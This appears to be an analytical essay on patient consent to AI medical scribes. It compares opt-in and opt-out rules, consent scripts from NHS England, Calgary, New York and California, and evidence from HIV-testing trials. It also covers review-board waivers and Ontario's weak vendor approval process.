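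Stricter rules for therapy fit what patients in New York and England said about sensitive topics, but the rules depend on the type of clinician, not on what the patient talks about. In Rhode Island, a patient who tells a therapist about her depression must give written consent to the recording. If she tells her family doctor the same thing, she need only be notified.

Other laws depend on what the software does. Texas lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they disclose its use, as the American Medical Association's *State legislative update* explains. A scribe that only writes notes probably doesn't trigger that rule, but it might if the vendor later added diagnostic suggestions.

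### How England's opt-out works

NHS England published its consent rules on March 24, 2026. They rest on the common law duty of confidentiality, under which a clinician can rely on implied consent to use a patient's information for that patient's care. NHS England treats note-taking with a scribe as part of that care, so clinicians don't have to ask for consent.

Clinicians have to tell patients about the scribe at the start of every session, because NHS England thinks it unreasonable to assume that patients know about such a new technology. They should do this before the software begins listening, and give patients enough time to understand and object. NHS England expects that clinicians may be able to stop telling patients who already know about scribes as the technology becomes familiar. The clinic has to prepare for refusals by choosing a product that can stop processing when someone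 objects and by making sure clinicians can write their own notes.

If a patient refuses the scribe, the clinician can't use it. The patient also has a right under UK data protection law to object to the processing of his data, though a clinic can sometimes override that objection if it has compelling grounds. This right matters mostly when a patient changes his mind. A refusal halfway through the visit applies only from then on, but he can still object to the clinic storing or using what the scribe has already recorded.

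The rules cover only the patient's own care. Research and the training of new AI products have different requirements, so a vendor can't treat a patient's silence as permission to build software from his visit. The English opt-out is therefore fairly modest, since silence permits the recording, the processing and the draft note. Under the less demanding theories of consent, a yes that the patient only half understood would be enough to permit the same uses.

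The advice on handling objections is more worrying. NHS England tells clinicians to explain how refusing might affect the patient's care, for instance by leaving less time for conversation or making the notes less structured. Clinicians may also try to resolve the patient's concerns, but should respect his wishes if he still objects. A shy patient who has just managed to say no then has to say it again. This may all be well meant and accurate, but it resembles the conversation in which Dr M got XY to give in.

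CTRC's script takes the opposite approach and promises that refusing "will not affect your care today". That is kinder but may not be quite true if the doctor then spends the visit typing. A clinician could avoid both problems by saying what will happen if the patient refuses before the patient answers, for example, "If you'd rather not, I'll type as we talk."

The July 2026 version of NHS England's adoption guidance asks clinics to monitor whether any groups of patients hesitate to seek care because they oppose scribes. That is a good idea, because a count of objections would miss people who stay away. The guidance also recommends teaching practitioners "how to gain permission from patients", which is odd wording because practitioners don't need permission under this system.

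### What the scripts tell patients

Whichever rule applies, patients know only what the clinic tells them. The next table compares four texts. *Suggested Patient Consent Script and Documentation Statement* is a July 2026 document from the Cumming School of Medicine in Calgary. CHCANYS's *Patient Informed Consent to the Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* is a draft form for patients to sign at community health centers in New York. The other two are the sample scripts from NHS England and CTRC.

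| Does the text mention it? | NHS England (opt-out) | Cumming School of Medicine (opt-in) | CHCANYS (opt-in) | CTRC (opt-in) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Yes | Partly: the tool "may process what we discuss" | Partly: the tool will "listen" | Yes |
| Vendor | No | No | No | No |
| Storage | Yes: deleted once the clinician has checked the notes | No | No | No |
| Errors | No | Yes | No | No |
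| Clinician review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right to refuse | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Secondary use | No | No | No | No |

All four texts include a promise that the clinician will review the note. In the Healthwatch poll, a promise to check the scribe's work was the most reassuring of the facts people considered. None of the texts mentions an outside company or what else it might do with the recording, although in New York most patients didn't want the vendor to have their data.

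NHS England's script does not tell patients that they can refuse. This is the most serious gap, because an opt-out depends on patients knowing that they can opt out. NHS England requires clinics to make patients aware of their right to object, but lets them do so in writing. Even Millum and Bromwich, whose account requires very little understanding, hold that a person must know that someone is seeking his consent and how to refuse. A patient who has heard only the script may not know either of these things.

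The New York form is opt-in, but patients would learn less from it than from NHS England's notice, and those who signed it as drafted could barely describe what they had agreed to. The form never states plainly that the tool records, and it tells the patient, "You will not know the ambient intelligence tool is being used". Patients who don't know that the scribe is on can hardly ask the doctor to stop it. The form also states that some tools help providers make diagnoses, without explaining whether this one does, and the signature covers all of the patient's visits.

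CTRC's script includes a line that could mislead patients, which is that the recording "is not used for your care beyond documentation". Many patients will hear this as a promise that nobody will use the recording for anything else, but it doesn't cover what the vendor does with the recording for its own purposes.

The Calgary script is the only one of the four that includes a statement that the draft may contain errors or omissions. Clinics are supposed to adapt the wording to how their product handles audio, which is sensible because a standard script can't cover every vendor's terms. But it comes with a ready-made chart entry recording that the clinician "reviewed and edited the final note". If a clinic pastes this into every chart, it will also appear in the notes that nobody checked, which is the kind of false statement that Saucedo alleges at Sharp. The entry for patients who change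 their minds records that the scribe was stopped, but not what happened to the audio it had already captured.

Some texts give patients more detail. *Patient handout for AI scribe*, from the British Columbia health authority Interior Health, explains that the system deletes temporary transcripts once the doctor saves the note, that the servers are in Canada and that the scribe carries some risks. It also promises that no data trains "public AI models", which leaves open whether data could train private ones.

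The seven facts can be stated quickly. A doctor whose contract allowed it could say: "I'd like to record this visit. An outside company's software will draft my note. It makes mistakes, so I check it before it goes in your record. The company deletes the recording after 14 days and can't use it for anything else. You can say no, now or later, and I'll type instead. Is that all right?" Those 57 words take about 23 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. If she can't truthfully say the sentence about deletion and other uses, the patient has even more reason to hear what the contract does allow.

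An opt-out version could use almost the same words. She would begin with "I'm going to record this visit" and drop the question at the end, which would save a second or two.

### What changing the default does

Nobody appears to have compared opt-in and opt-out rules for AI scribes. The best evidence on how much the rule can matter comes from HIV testing. Montoy, Dow and Kaplan (2016), in *Patient choice in opt-in, active choice, and opt-out HIV screening*, randomized 4,800 patients in an urban teaching hospital's emergency department to one of three offers of a rapid test. I.M. Matters' *Patients more likely to accept ‘opt-out’ HIV screening in ED* (2016) gives the wording of each offer.

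| Offer | What staff told patients | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | They could let staff know if they wanted a test | 38.0% |
| Active choice | "Would you like a test today?" | 51.3% |
| Opt-out | "You will be tested unless you decline" | 65.9% |

For scribes, the first two offers would both count as opt-in, since nothing happens unless the patient says yes. "Do I have your permission?" is an active choice, so the useful comparison is between its 51.3% acceptance rate and the opt-out's 65.9%. Telling patients instead of asking them raised acceptance by 14.6 percentage points, far more than chance could explain in groups of about 1,600. If everyone who would accept when asked would also accept when told, about 22% of those who accepted under the opt-out would not have accepted if asked.

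Some of those people probably didn't mind either way, and others may have taken the announcement as advice to get tested. Because their acceptance depended on the wording, it is weak evidence of what they wanted. The Hospitalist reports on a later trial by the same team that also offered some patients up to $10 to take the test. Moving from opt-in to opt-out changed behavior more than the largest payment did. An editorial quoted in Medical Xpress' *Can we improve acceptance of HIV testing?* (2016) concluded that "the ask" is probably as important as "the test".

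An opt-out policy would almost certainly raise acceptance less for scribes than it did for HIV tests. At a clinic where 98% of patients already say yes, it can add two percentage points at most. In the HIV trial, nonclinical staff made the offer, whereas patients usually hear about a scribe from the doctor whose help they need, and many may agree to whatever the doctor proposes. A clinic also has less justification for steering patients toward a scribe. A hospital can argue that an HIV test is good for the patient, but a scribe's clearest benefit is to the doctor.

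Ordinary hospital programs have produced messier results than the trial. *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction with Emergency Department Opt-In and Opt-Out* reports on two phases of HIV screening. Staff offered the test to 27.9% of eligible patients in the opt-in phase and 75.8% in the opt-out phase. But acceptance among those offered it fell from 62.7% to 30.9%, and a quarter of the patients who accepted in the opt-out phase never completed the test. The department screened almost the same share of eligible patients in both phases (17.4% and 17.5%).

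The comparison was not randomized, and much else may have changed between the phases. But the fall most likely happened because staff in the opt-in phase mostly approached people they expected to accept, much as some doctors choose whom to ask about a scribe. An opt-out policy may therefore change clinicians' behavior as much as patients'. If telling everyone is routine, fewer doctors will skip the patients they think would object.

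An opt-out policy doesn't guarantee acceptance either. At a hospital in Singapore, 32,675 of 41,543 eligible patients (79%) opted out of HIV testing, according to *Opt-out of Voluntary HIV Testing*. Most people may refuse, whatever the default, when they know about a choice and care about the result.

AI scribes resemble the use of health records more than they resemble blood tests, because with both scribes and records the patient has to do nothing and may notice nothing. England's national data opt-out lets people stop the health service from using their confidential information for research and planning. Only about one person in twenty has used it, but more than a million people opted out in June 2021, amid publicity about a plan to collect GPs' records centrally. Some were reacting to the new plan, but many had presumably never heard of the opt-out before. Until then, the health service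 had treated them the same as everyone else who hadn't opted out.

The national opt-out doesn't apply to scribes that clinicians use for a patient's own care. A patient who opted out in 2021 still has to object to the scribe in the consulting room, even if she assumes that the health service won't send her information to companies.

### When silence is enough

Supporters of an opt-out often argue that it saves time. It does where a poster can replace the conversation, as Nova Scotia allows for streaming scribes. It saves very little where clinicians have to explain the scribe aloud at every session, because the explanation takes most of the time and asking for consent takes almost none. A clinic might also save time because fewer patients ask questions after an announcement than after a request for consent, but it ought to be discussing those questions with patients.

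A better argument for the opt-out is that it lets the clinic claim less. The clinic can honestly report that it told the patient and he didn't object. It can't write "informed consent obtained" in the chart, and it has to defend the vendor contract and the accuracy of the notes on their merits. An opt-in clinic can more easily treat a yes as settling these questions, even when the patient understood only that the doctor would record the visit. Manson and O'Neill's approach also partly supports the opt-out. If the patient waives little by letting a scribe write his own note, the clinic may not need an elaborate procedure to establish the waiver.

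When a policy lets patients opt out, a patient may stay quiet because he is content, because he didn't hear the announcement, because he doesn't know he can refuse, or because interrupting the doctor feels rude. A doctor who asks permission expects an answer, which may be "no," whereas a patient who hears only an announcement has to raise the objection himself. Faden and Beauchamp would doubt that a patient who merely stays quiet has authorized anything.

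Suppose 20 of 100 patients would rather not have a scribe, but only half of those 20 know they can object. If the ten who know all object, 90 patients stay silent. Ten of those 90 are unwilling, but their records at the clinic look the same as those of the other 80.

People can express a choice by staying silent, under the right conditions. If a teacher says "I'll open the window unless anyone minds", looks around the room and waits, the students who say nothing have agreed. They know what she is about to do and that she will take silence as agreement, and they can object without difficulty or consequence. With a scribe, the clinician should therefore mention the recording and the right to refuse it together, then pause before switching anything on. A sign or a privacy notice can't replace this exchange, because nobody can see whether the patient has read it. If a patient needs an interpreter,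 the interpreter has to convey what the clinician says. The clinician should also address companions, because a patient's silence doesn't show whether his wife minds.

The clinician also has to accept an objection the first time. If she responds by listing the drawbacks of opting out, patients will learn that objecting leads to an argument. An opt-out policy should cover only note-taking for the patient's own care, as it does in England. A patient can reasonably be expected to object to something happening in front of him, but not to a use of his recording that he has never imagined.

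A clinic with an opt-out policy could check whether patients who don't object are actually consenting by asking a sample of them, on the day of the visit, whether they knew they could refuse. If most didn't know, the clinic has been treating notice as consent.

Clinics may not be able to use an opt-out policy where the law requires everyone in a conversation to agree to its recording. Companies that record phone calls commonly announce it and treat staying on the line as agreement, so a court might accept a patient's silence after a clear announcement as consent. But CTRC advises against relying on implied consent in California, and a clinic that did so there would be taking a large legal risk when it could ask patients a short question instead.

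The comparison with England also weakens the case for opt-outs elsewhere. An English patient's silence permits little, because the rules don't let it count as consent to research or product training. If an American clinic copied the opt-out but its contract let the vendor develop products from patients' conversations, the clinic would be treating silence as consent to that use too.

### Telling patients early and asking in the room

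Some Australian advice resembles the two-step process that Lawrence and colleagues recommend, with an explanation before the visit and confirmation in the room. In *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, the Health Professional Councils Authority in New South Wales suggests seeking consent before the consultation, because the discussion can take time and patients need a chance to think. MIPS recommends providing information on the clinic's website and at reception, then seeking consent at the consultation.

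Prince Edward Island already works roughly this way. Patients first get a privacy notice. The clinician then asks whether they have had a chance to read it and ask questions, whether they agree to the scribe, and whether they understand that their consent will continue. No published trial appears to have tested whether patients under such a system understand more or refuse more freely.

The experiments on website terms suggest how sending a notice before the visit could go wrong. Three quarters of NameDrop's users skipped the privacy policy, and a patient who has skipped the clinic's notice will probably still say yes when the doctor asks if he has had a chance to read it, because he did have the chance. The doctor may then leave out the explanation, thinking the notice has already provided it, and the patient ends up knowing less than if the clinic had sent nothing. Patients who don't use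 the portal, or who walk in without an appointment, may never see the notice.

So the doctor should give the short explanation in the room even if the patient says he has read the notice. The notice is still useful for patients who want to think it over or refuse from home. An early refusal has to appear in the chart where the doctor will see it before the visit, and she has to leave the scribe off without asking why. The clinic should still ask a patient who doesn't answer the notice, because treating silence as agreement would turn the two-step process into an opt-out by email.

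Prince Edward Island's continuing consent would save much of the time that asking takes. In the Los Angeles trial, the better scribe saved about 23 seconds a note, so giving the 23-second explanation at every visit would use up that saving. If the doctor gave the full explanation once and afterward asked only "I'm using the scribe again, is that still all right?", the reminder would take perhaps four seconds and give a patient who now wants to talk about his drinking an easy chance to say no. The clinic would need to repeat the full explanation whenever it changed vendors, kept recordings for longer or turned on a new function, because the patient had agreed to a different arrangement.

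## Institutional review as a substitute for individual consent

A patient in an examination room can't find out whether a vendor deletes its recordings, but a hospital can demand proof before it signs the contract. So instead of asking each patient, a committee or regulator could examine the AI scribe and decide for everyone. Medical research has long had a version of this. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves studies of people, can sometimes excuse researchers from seeking consent.

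### When a review board can waive consent

The conditions come from the Common Rule, which governs research that federal agencies conduct or support. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an IRB can waive consent only if it finds that all five of these hold:

1. The study carries no more than minimal risk, meaning that any likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination.
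2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. If the study uses identifiable information, the researchers could not practicably do it without the identifying details.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
5. The researchers will give participants more information afterward, whenever that is appropriate.

A hospital that simply starts using a scribe doesn't need a waiver, because the rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The conditions for a waiver are still a good test of when a committee could reasonably decide for patients. Suppose a hospital with a federal grant wants to record visits at half its clinics, chosen at random, and to study AI drafts and signed notes it already has on file.

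| Condition | Recording new visits | Studying drafts and notes on file |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Arguable, since it depends on how many errors doctors catch | Probably, if the data stay secure |
| Impracticable without a waiver | No, because doctors can ask | Often, because some patients will have moved or died |
| Identifying details necessary | Yes, because a recording contains the patient's voice | Perhaps not, if the text is still useful without names |
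| No harm to rights and welfare | Doubtful, and no where the law requires everyone's agreement | Probably, unless the hospital promised not to do this |
| Information afterward | Easy | Possible, through the patient portal |

A consent waiver requires that the research could not practicably be done without it, and recording most clearly fails that test. Physicians in the Los Angeles trial had to get spoken consent, and they still used an AI scribe in about 15,000 visits. A waiver would also lift only the federal research requirement, so a doctor in California would still need everyone in the room to agree to the recording.

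Under the Common Rule, if someone is asked for broad consent to the storage and later research use of their identifiable information and refuses, an IRB cannot waive consent for those uses. Hospitals could sensibly adopt the same principle for scribes. A committee might excuse a hospital from asking patients about some uses of their data, but it shouldn't overrule patients who have already refused.

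### The dispute over research in ordinary care

Faden and Beauchamp, who set one of the most demanding standards for consent in 1986, asked with Nancy Kass in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 whether researchers should always need informed consent to compare treatments by assigning patients at random. "Our answer to this question is no," they wrote, in a passage Gardner reproduces in *Quote*. They added that going ahead without written consent would often be unethical, but made an exception for a mature "learning health care system", which routinely studies its own care to improve it and has strong ethical oversight.

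The two positions are compatible because the earlier book explained what authorization is and the later article dealt with when researchers need it. According to an announcement carried by Newswise, ethics committees with a significant number of patient members would sort studies into three tiers. A study with no negative effect on anything that matters to patients could proceed after a public notice. If the negative effects were minor but meaningful, the researchers would notify the affected patients, who could decline. A study that might harm patients would need their written consent. A study comparing email and text reminders to take medicine, or one comparing two common blood-pressure drugs, might qualify for one of the first two tiers.

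A scribe probably belongs in the middle tier. Note-taking rarely changes the treatment, but the test covers patients' values as well as their health, and many New York patients said they would censor themselves if a scribe was on. The middle tier is much like England's opt-out, with notice and a right to refuse, so even this permissive proposal would not let a hospital record patients without telling them. The proposal also called for safeguards that, by its own account, no health system yet had.

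In the same issue, Scott Kim and Franklin Miller proposed a short spoken consent within the visit. While discussing treatment, the doctor would explain why the trial was being done and that chance would decide which drug the patient got, then let the patient agree or decline. In a set of lecture slides, *Comparative Effectiveness Trials and Informed Consent*, Miller focuses mainly on respect for patients, since choosing at random between two approved drugs may leave them no worse off. He argues that patients expect a doctor to choose with them in mind and are entitled to know when a trial has replaced the doctor's judgment.

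Miller argues that a trial changes the relationship between doctor and patient even if a doctor with no evidence for either drug already chooses more or less at random, because the choice now serves a scientific question. He also doubts that a general announcement about trials would be enough, since patients wouldn't know whether their own prescription came from the doctor or from a computer. A poster saying that a clinic "may use AI scribes" has the same defect, because patients wouldn't know whether the microphone is on during their visit.

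Miller is more permissive about hospital procedures that apply to everyone. A hospital can choose a disinfectant soap or a staffing pattern without consulting patients, and he thinks it can randomize such choices without their consent. *Ethical and regulatory issues of pragmatic cluster randomized trials* gives a similar example, a trial of bathing practices to prevent infections. When a whole hospital adopts one practice, individual patients may have no choice to make.

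A hospital needs one contract with a scribe vendor, so it can't let patients choose the vendor at each visit. It can let each patient decide about recording, though, because the doctor can leave the microphone off for one patient without affecting the next. *Patients' views concerning research on medical practices* describes group discussions in which 96 people considered hypothetical studies. Their desire to be notified and asked was more prominent for comparisons of treatments than for studies of hospital operations. That doesn't settle the matter for scribes, which hospitals see as operational equipment but which record what patients tell their doctors in confidence.

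### What critics took from the SUPPORT trial

Opponents of looser consent often cite SUPPORT, a trial that randomly assigned extremely premature babies to a higher (91–95%) or lower (85–89%) target for blood oxygen saturation. Researchers then counted deaths and cases of a severe eye disease that can cause blindness. *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management* reports that in 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections faulted the consent process for failing to describe reasonably foreseeable risks, including blindness and death. The investigators, many bioethicists and the heads of government funding agencies defended the consent process, arguing that both targets were within usual care.

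In *Informed Consent and Standard of Care*, Macklin and Shepherd sided with the regulator. *Comparative Effectiveness Research Should Include Risks of Standard Care* (2018) argues that the risks of standard treatments become risks of research once a study randomizes patients between them. It warns that patients who aren't told about those risks start to resemble people whom researchers exploited in the past because they were conveniently available and needed care. According to *Informed consent, standard of care debated at OHRP meeting*, Michael Carome of the watchdog group Public Citizen said at a public meeting on the case that it showed an urgent need to strengthen consent. The regulator later issued guidance, quoted by Albert Einstein College of Medicine, that researchers must generally disclose the risks their study sets out to evaluate.

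The stakes with a scribe are far lower, and the parents in SUPPORT at least signed forms. But a hospital that pilots a scribe partly to learn how often it makes mistakes should mention mistakes in its explanation. The risks still matter to patients even though every other hospital uses scribes. The hospitals' own review boards had approved the SUPPORT forms before the regulator objected, so a committee's approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has noticed what families would want to know.

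Much of this dispute depends on what consent is for. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, a review of the literature, finds that most authors treat consent as protection against the added risks of research, and so want little or none of it for low-risk trials. The other view is that people have a right not to take part in experiments without agreeing, whatever the risk. A competent committee could replace consent if its only purpose is to protect people from harm, and might do better than a patient in pain, but if consent is the exercise of a right, the committee would be exercising a right that belongs to someone else. Both views seem partly correct for scribes, because the accuracy of the notes mainly concerns protecting patients from harm, while recording the visit mainly concerns their rights.

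### Research or quality improvement

Hospitals can avoid research review by classing a project as quality improvement. In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, Faden, Kass and colleagues warned that research and quality improvement are hard to distinguish. They argued that because research brings more oversight, hospitals have "dubious incentives" to redesign projects so they don't count as research.

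The New York and Stanford scribe studies counted as quality improvement, although other hospitals can learn from both. That classification probably made little difference to the patients who answered the surveys, since they could have chosen not to respond. It matters more when researchers study patients' records without contacting them.

In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) used data from pilots of two AI scribes at the University of California, Irvine, between late 2023 and mid-2025. The university's IRB approved the study and waived both consent and the authorization that HIPAA can require for research. The researchers extracted 98,331 pairs, each with an AI draft of one section of a note and the clinician's final version. The final version was empty in nearly a third of the pairs, and the researchers searched the other 66,297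 for 251 words and phrases that can stigmatize patients.

At least one of these terms appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians removed every such term from 2,371 sections but introduced at least one into 4,074 sections that had none. The percentages overstate how often notes disparage anyone, since "control" and "believes" made up more than half of the matches in the drafts, and "control" must often refer to blood pressure or diabetes. The increase is more informative, because it means that on this measure clinicians made the drafts slightly worse during a review meant to improve them. The words they most often added were "states" and "apparently", which can imply that the doctor doubts the patient.

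The waiver was probably reasonable. Contacting everyone behind 98,331 drafts would have been impractical, and the main danger to patients was a leak. But the study depended on the health system keeping the drafts after clinicians finished with them. A patient who agreed to "record the visit and write my notes" wouldn't expect that. A hospital that keeps drafts for research could easily mention it in its privacy notice.

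The hospital might have been able to do much the same analysis without a waiver by classing it as quality improvement. The Common Rule also exempts some research that only analyzes identifiable health information, when HIPAA already regulates that use as research or as part of running the hospital. Patients would have had no say either way. Hospitals would do better to base oversight on who receives the information, whether the recipients can identify the patient, and what they will do with it.

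The secondary use that patients have most reason to question is a vendor training a commercial model on their recordings. The Common Rule also usually does not cover this work when the vendor funds it alone, because no federal agency conducts or supports it. An IRB might therefore review a university's study of old drafts but never see the vendor's plans for the audio.

### What English clinics have to check

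NHS England tells clinics to appoint a clinical safety officer and prepare a safety case before they turn on a scribe. A safety case is a documented argument that the product is safe enough for the setting. It goes with a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the clinic will do about it. For example, the scribe might record an allergy the patient doesn't have, so the clinic would set out its safeguards against that error and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The supplier has to prepare a separate safety case for the product itself.

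The clinic must also complete a data protection impact assessment, which examines what personal data the scribe collects, why, who receives it and how to reduce the risks. The NHS's *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA* gives clinics a form to start from. This will help a small practice with no data protection expert, but a clinic can also easily fill in the template without investigating anything. NHS England warns that these assessments can be difficult when it is unclear how another company's AI works.

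Suppliers on the national registry of AI scribes certify themselves. NHS England does only "preliminary completion checks" and does not endorse any supplier. When it invited suppliers to apply, it asked for evidence of benefit in the relevant care setting but accepted case studies or reports as that evidence. The registry is still useful because it puts each supplier's documents in one place, but someone at the hospital has to read them critically.

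The notice also required suppliers to hold class 1 medical device status. Class 1 is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally declare their own devices compliant. By July 2026 the guidance called for registration with the medicines and devices regulator only "as applicable", because a product's legal status depends on its intended purpose.

NHS England's rules for the period after approval are better. Clinics should collect and analyze their own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer, and review any change in what the product does. Pilots can last no more than four months, and suppliers can't use them to avoid the usual standards. The clinic may also be liable if a patient sues over an AI error, which gives it a financial reason to take the checks seriously. However, the guidance doesn't show how many clinics follow it.

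### How Ontario approved 20 scribes

Ontario provides the clearest public evidence of how a review can go wrong. In April 2025 its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, set up an arrangement for doctors and clinics to buy scribes from 20 approved vendors. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), vendors first attested that they met certain requirements. Evaluators then scored them out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 to qualify.

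| Criterion | Maximum points | Average score of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |
| Independent audit report on security | 20 | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Controls on bias | 10 | 6 |

A vendor's presence in Ontario counted almost eight times as much as the accuracy of its notes. This stage had no minimum scores for individual criteria, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and security controls and still reached the 371 points it needed.

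The agency also took vendors at their word on matters that patients couldn't check. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no independent audit report or security certification, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessment. The evaluators accepted the vendors' confirmation that data stayed in Canada. They asked vendors to describe their bias controls but didn't ask for test results.

The accuracy test was also weak. Vendors produced the notes themselves and had to attest only that they hadn't edited them, so they could have run each test recording several times and submitted the best result. Evaluators still found inaccuracies in the notes from all 20 approved products.

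Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes Crawford, the minister responsible, as insisting that these errors arose in testing, not in medical appointments. That was true of the notes in question, but doctors could then buy the products that wrote them. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the agency's reliance on unverified claims was a more important finding than the errors that made headlines. That seems right, because errors in a test are useful if the reviewer acts on them.

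Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to require evidence of bias testing. It said its current contracts already required annual security audit reports. It refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, and it promised only to "consider" live demonstrations. It also said it would look into whether scribes could require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed each note.

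The auditor cited England as a better example, partly because the NHS had told clinics to use scribes registered as class I medical devices. The comparison is too generous to England, because much of its national process also relies on what suppliers say about themselves.

Official approval also protects patients only if their doctors use approved products, and Ontario clinics can still buy others. In September 2024, before the approval scheme began, an unapproved AI transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients at an Ontario hospital meeting. A former staff member had used the tool, and it automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. British GPs often choose their own scribes too, so many may be using software that nobody at the practice has reviewed.

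### What a committee can do and what it can't

A good committee can discover problems that no individual patient could. Suppose an AI scribe adds a nonexistent allergy to one note in 100. A patient with four visits a year would receive such a note about once in 25 years, and might not notice the error. A hospital that compared 300 notes with their recordings would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. It could also test whether the scribe does worse with some accents or with interpreters. The UC Irvine study found a pattern in clinicians' edits that nobody could have seen by reading a single chart.

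A hospital can also negotiate terms, whereas a patient can only accept or refuse the scribe as it is. The hospital can insist that the vendor delete audio within two weeks, not use it to train models, and announce new functions in advance. If the vendor breaks these terms, the hospital can sue or cancel the contract. It can keep checking the scribe after each software update, long after the patient has consented. If the scribe turns out to be unsafe, the hospital can turn it off for everyone, including patients who would never have thought to object.

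Institutional review doesn't give the hospital permission to record a particular person. A building inspector can certify that a plumber does good work but can't let the plumber into someone's house. Likewise, a committee can find that a scribe is accurate and secure, but the claim not to be recorded belongs to the patient, so the committee can't waive it. *Ethical and regulatory issues of pragmatic cluster randomized trials* similarly distinguishes an institution's permission to approach a group for research from any consent its members may have to give.

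Hospitals record people with security cameras in corridors without asking each of them, but people in a corridor know that strangers can see them. The Common Rule's definition of private information includes behavior in a setting where someone can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording, and for most patients an examination room is still such a place. If scribes become universal, patients will come to expect to be recorded, but they won't necessarily agree to it, and some may say less as a result.

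Sreenivasan argues that independent review can make up for a participant's poor understanding, which suggests a more modest role for committees. On this view, a committee can reduce how much a patient has to understand for his consent to count, but someone still has to ask him. A patient who doesn't grasp the details has less to lose if reviewers have confirmed that the vendor only processes audio for the clinic and then deletes it, but not if they merely accepted the vendor's word, as Ontario's reviewers did on where it stored data.

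### Who speaks for patients

A committee is a poor substitute for patients if none of its members share their concerns. Under the Common Rule, an ordinary IRB meeting needs only one member present whose main concerns are nonscientific, and that person could be a lawyer or a chaplain. Faden, Beauchamp and Kass wanted far more patient representation. Supply Ontario consulted the health ministry and two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, when it designed its process, and medical professionals from those two bodies judged the notes. The auditor names no patient group among those Supply Ontario consulted.

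NHS England had input from the data protection regulator and from the National Data Guardian, an official who advocates for patients' confidentiality, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). Such officials know the law better than most patients do, but they may be less likely to ask whether a patient would still tell the doctor about her drinking with an AI scribe recording.

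The institution reviewing the scribe usually also wants it. It hopes to save clinicians' time, it may have already announced the purchase, and every refusal makes the product less useful. Purchasers can also have other aims, such as a local presence, to which Ontario assigned 159 points. A hospital can reduce these conflicts by keeping anyone who negotiated the contract off the review committee and giving the committee real power to reject the product.

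Many American hospitals now have committees that vet AI tools, but published accounts of what they checked before approving a scribe are hard to find. Contracts may be one reason. Zhou and colleagues call the two products at UC Irvine "Vendor A" and "Vendor B" to preserve "contractual and institutional confidentiality", so other hospitals can't use the results to choose between the products, and patients can't find out which company's product produced the drafts.

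A hospital that wants patients to rely on its review should publish a one- or two-page summary that names the vendor, gives the error rate in the hospital's own tests, and states how long the vendor keeps recordings and what else it may do with them. Few patients would read it, but journalists, patient groups and other hospitals would, and doctors could use it to answer patients' questions. If a vendor's contract forbids the hospital to publish this information, the review committee should reject the product.
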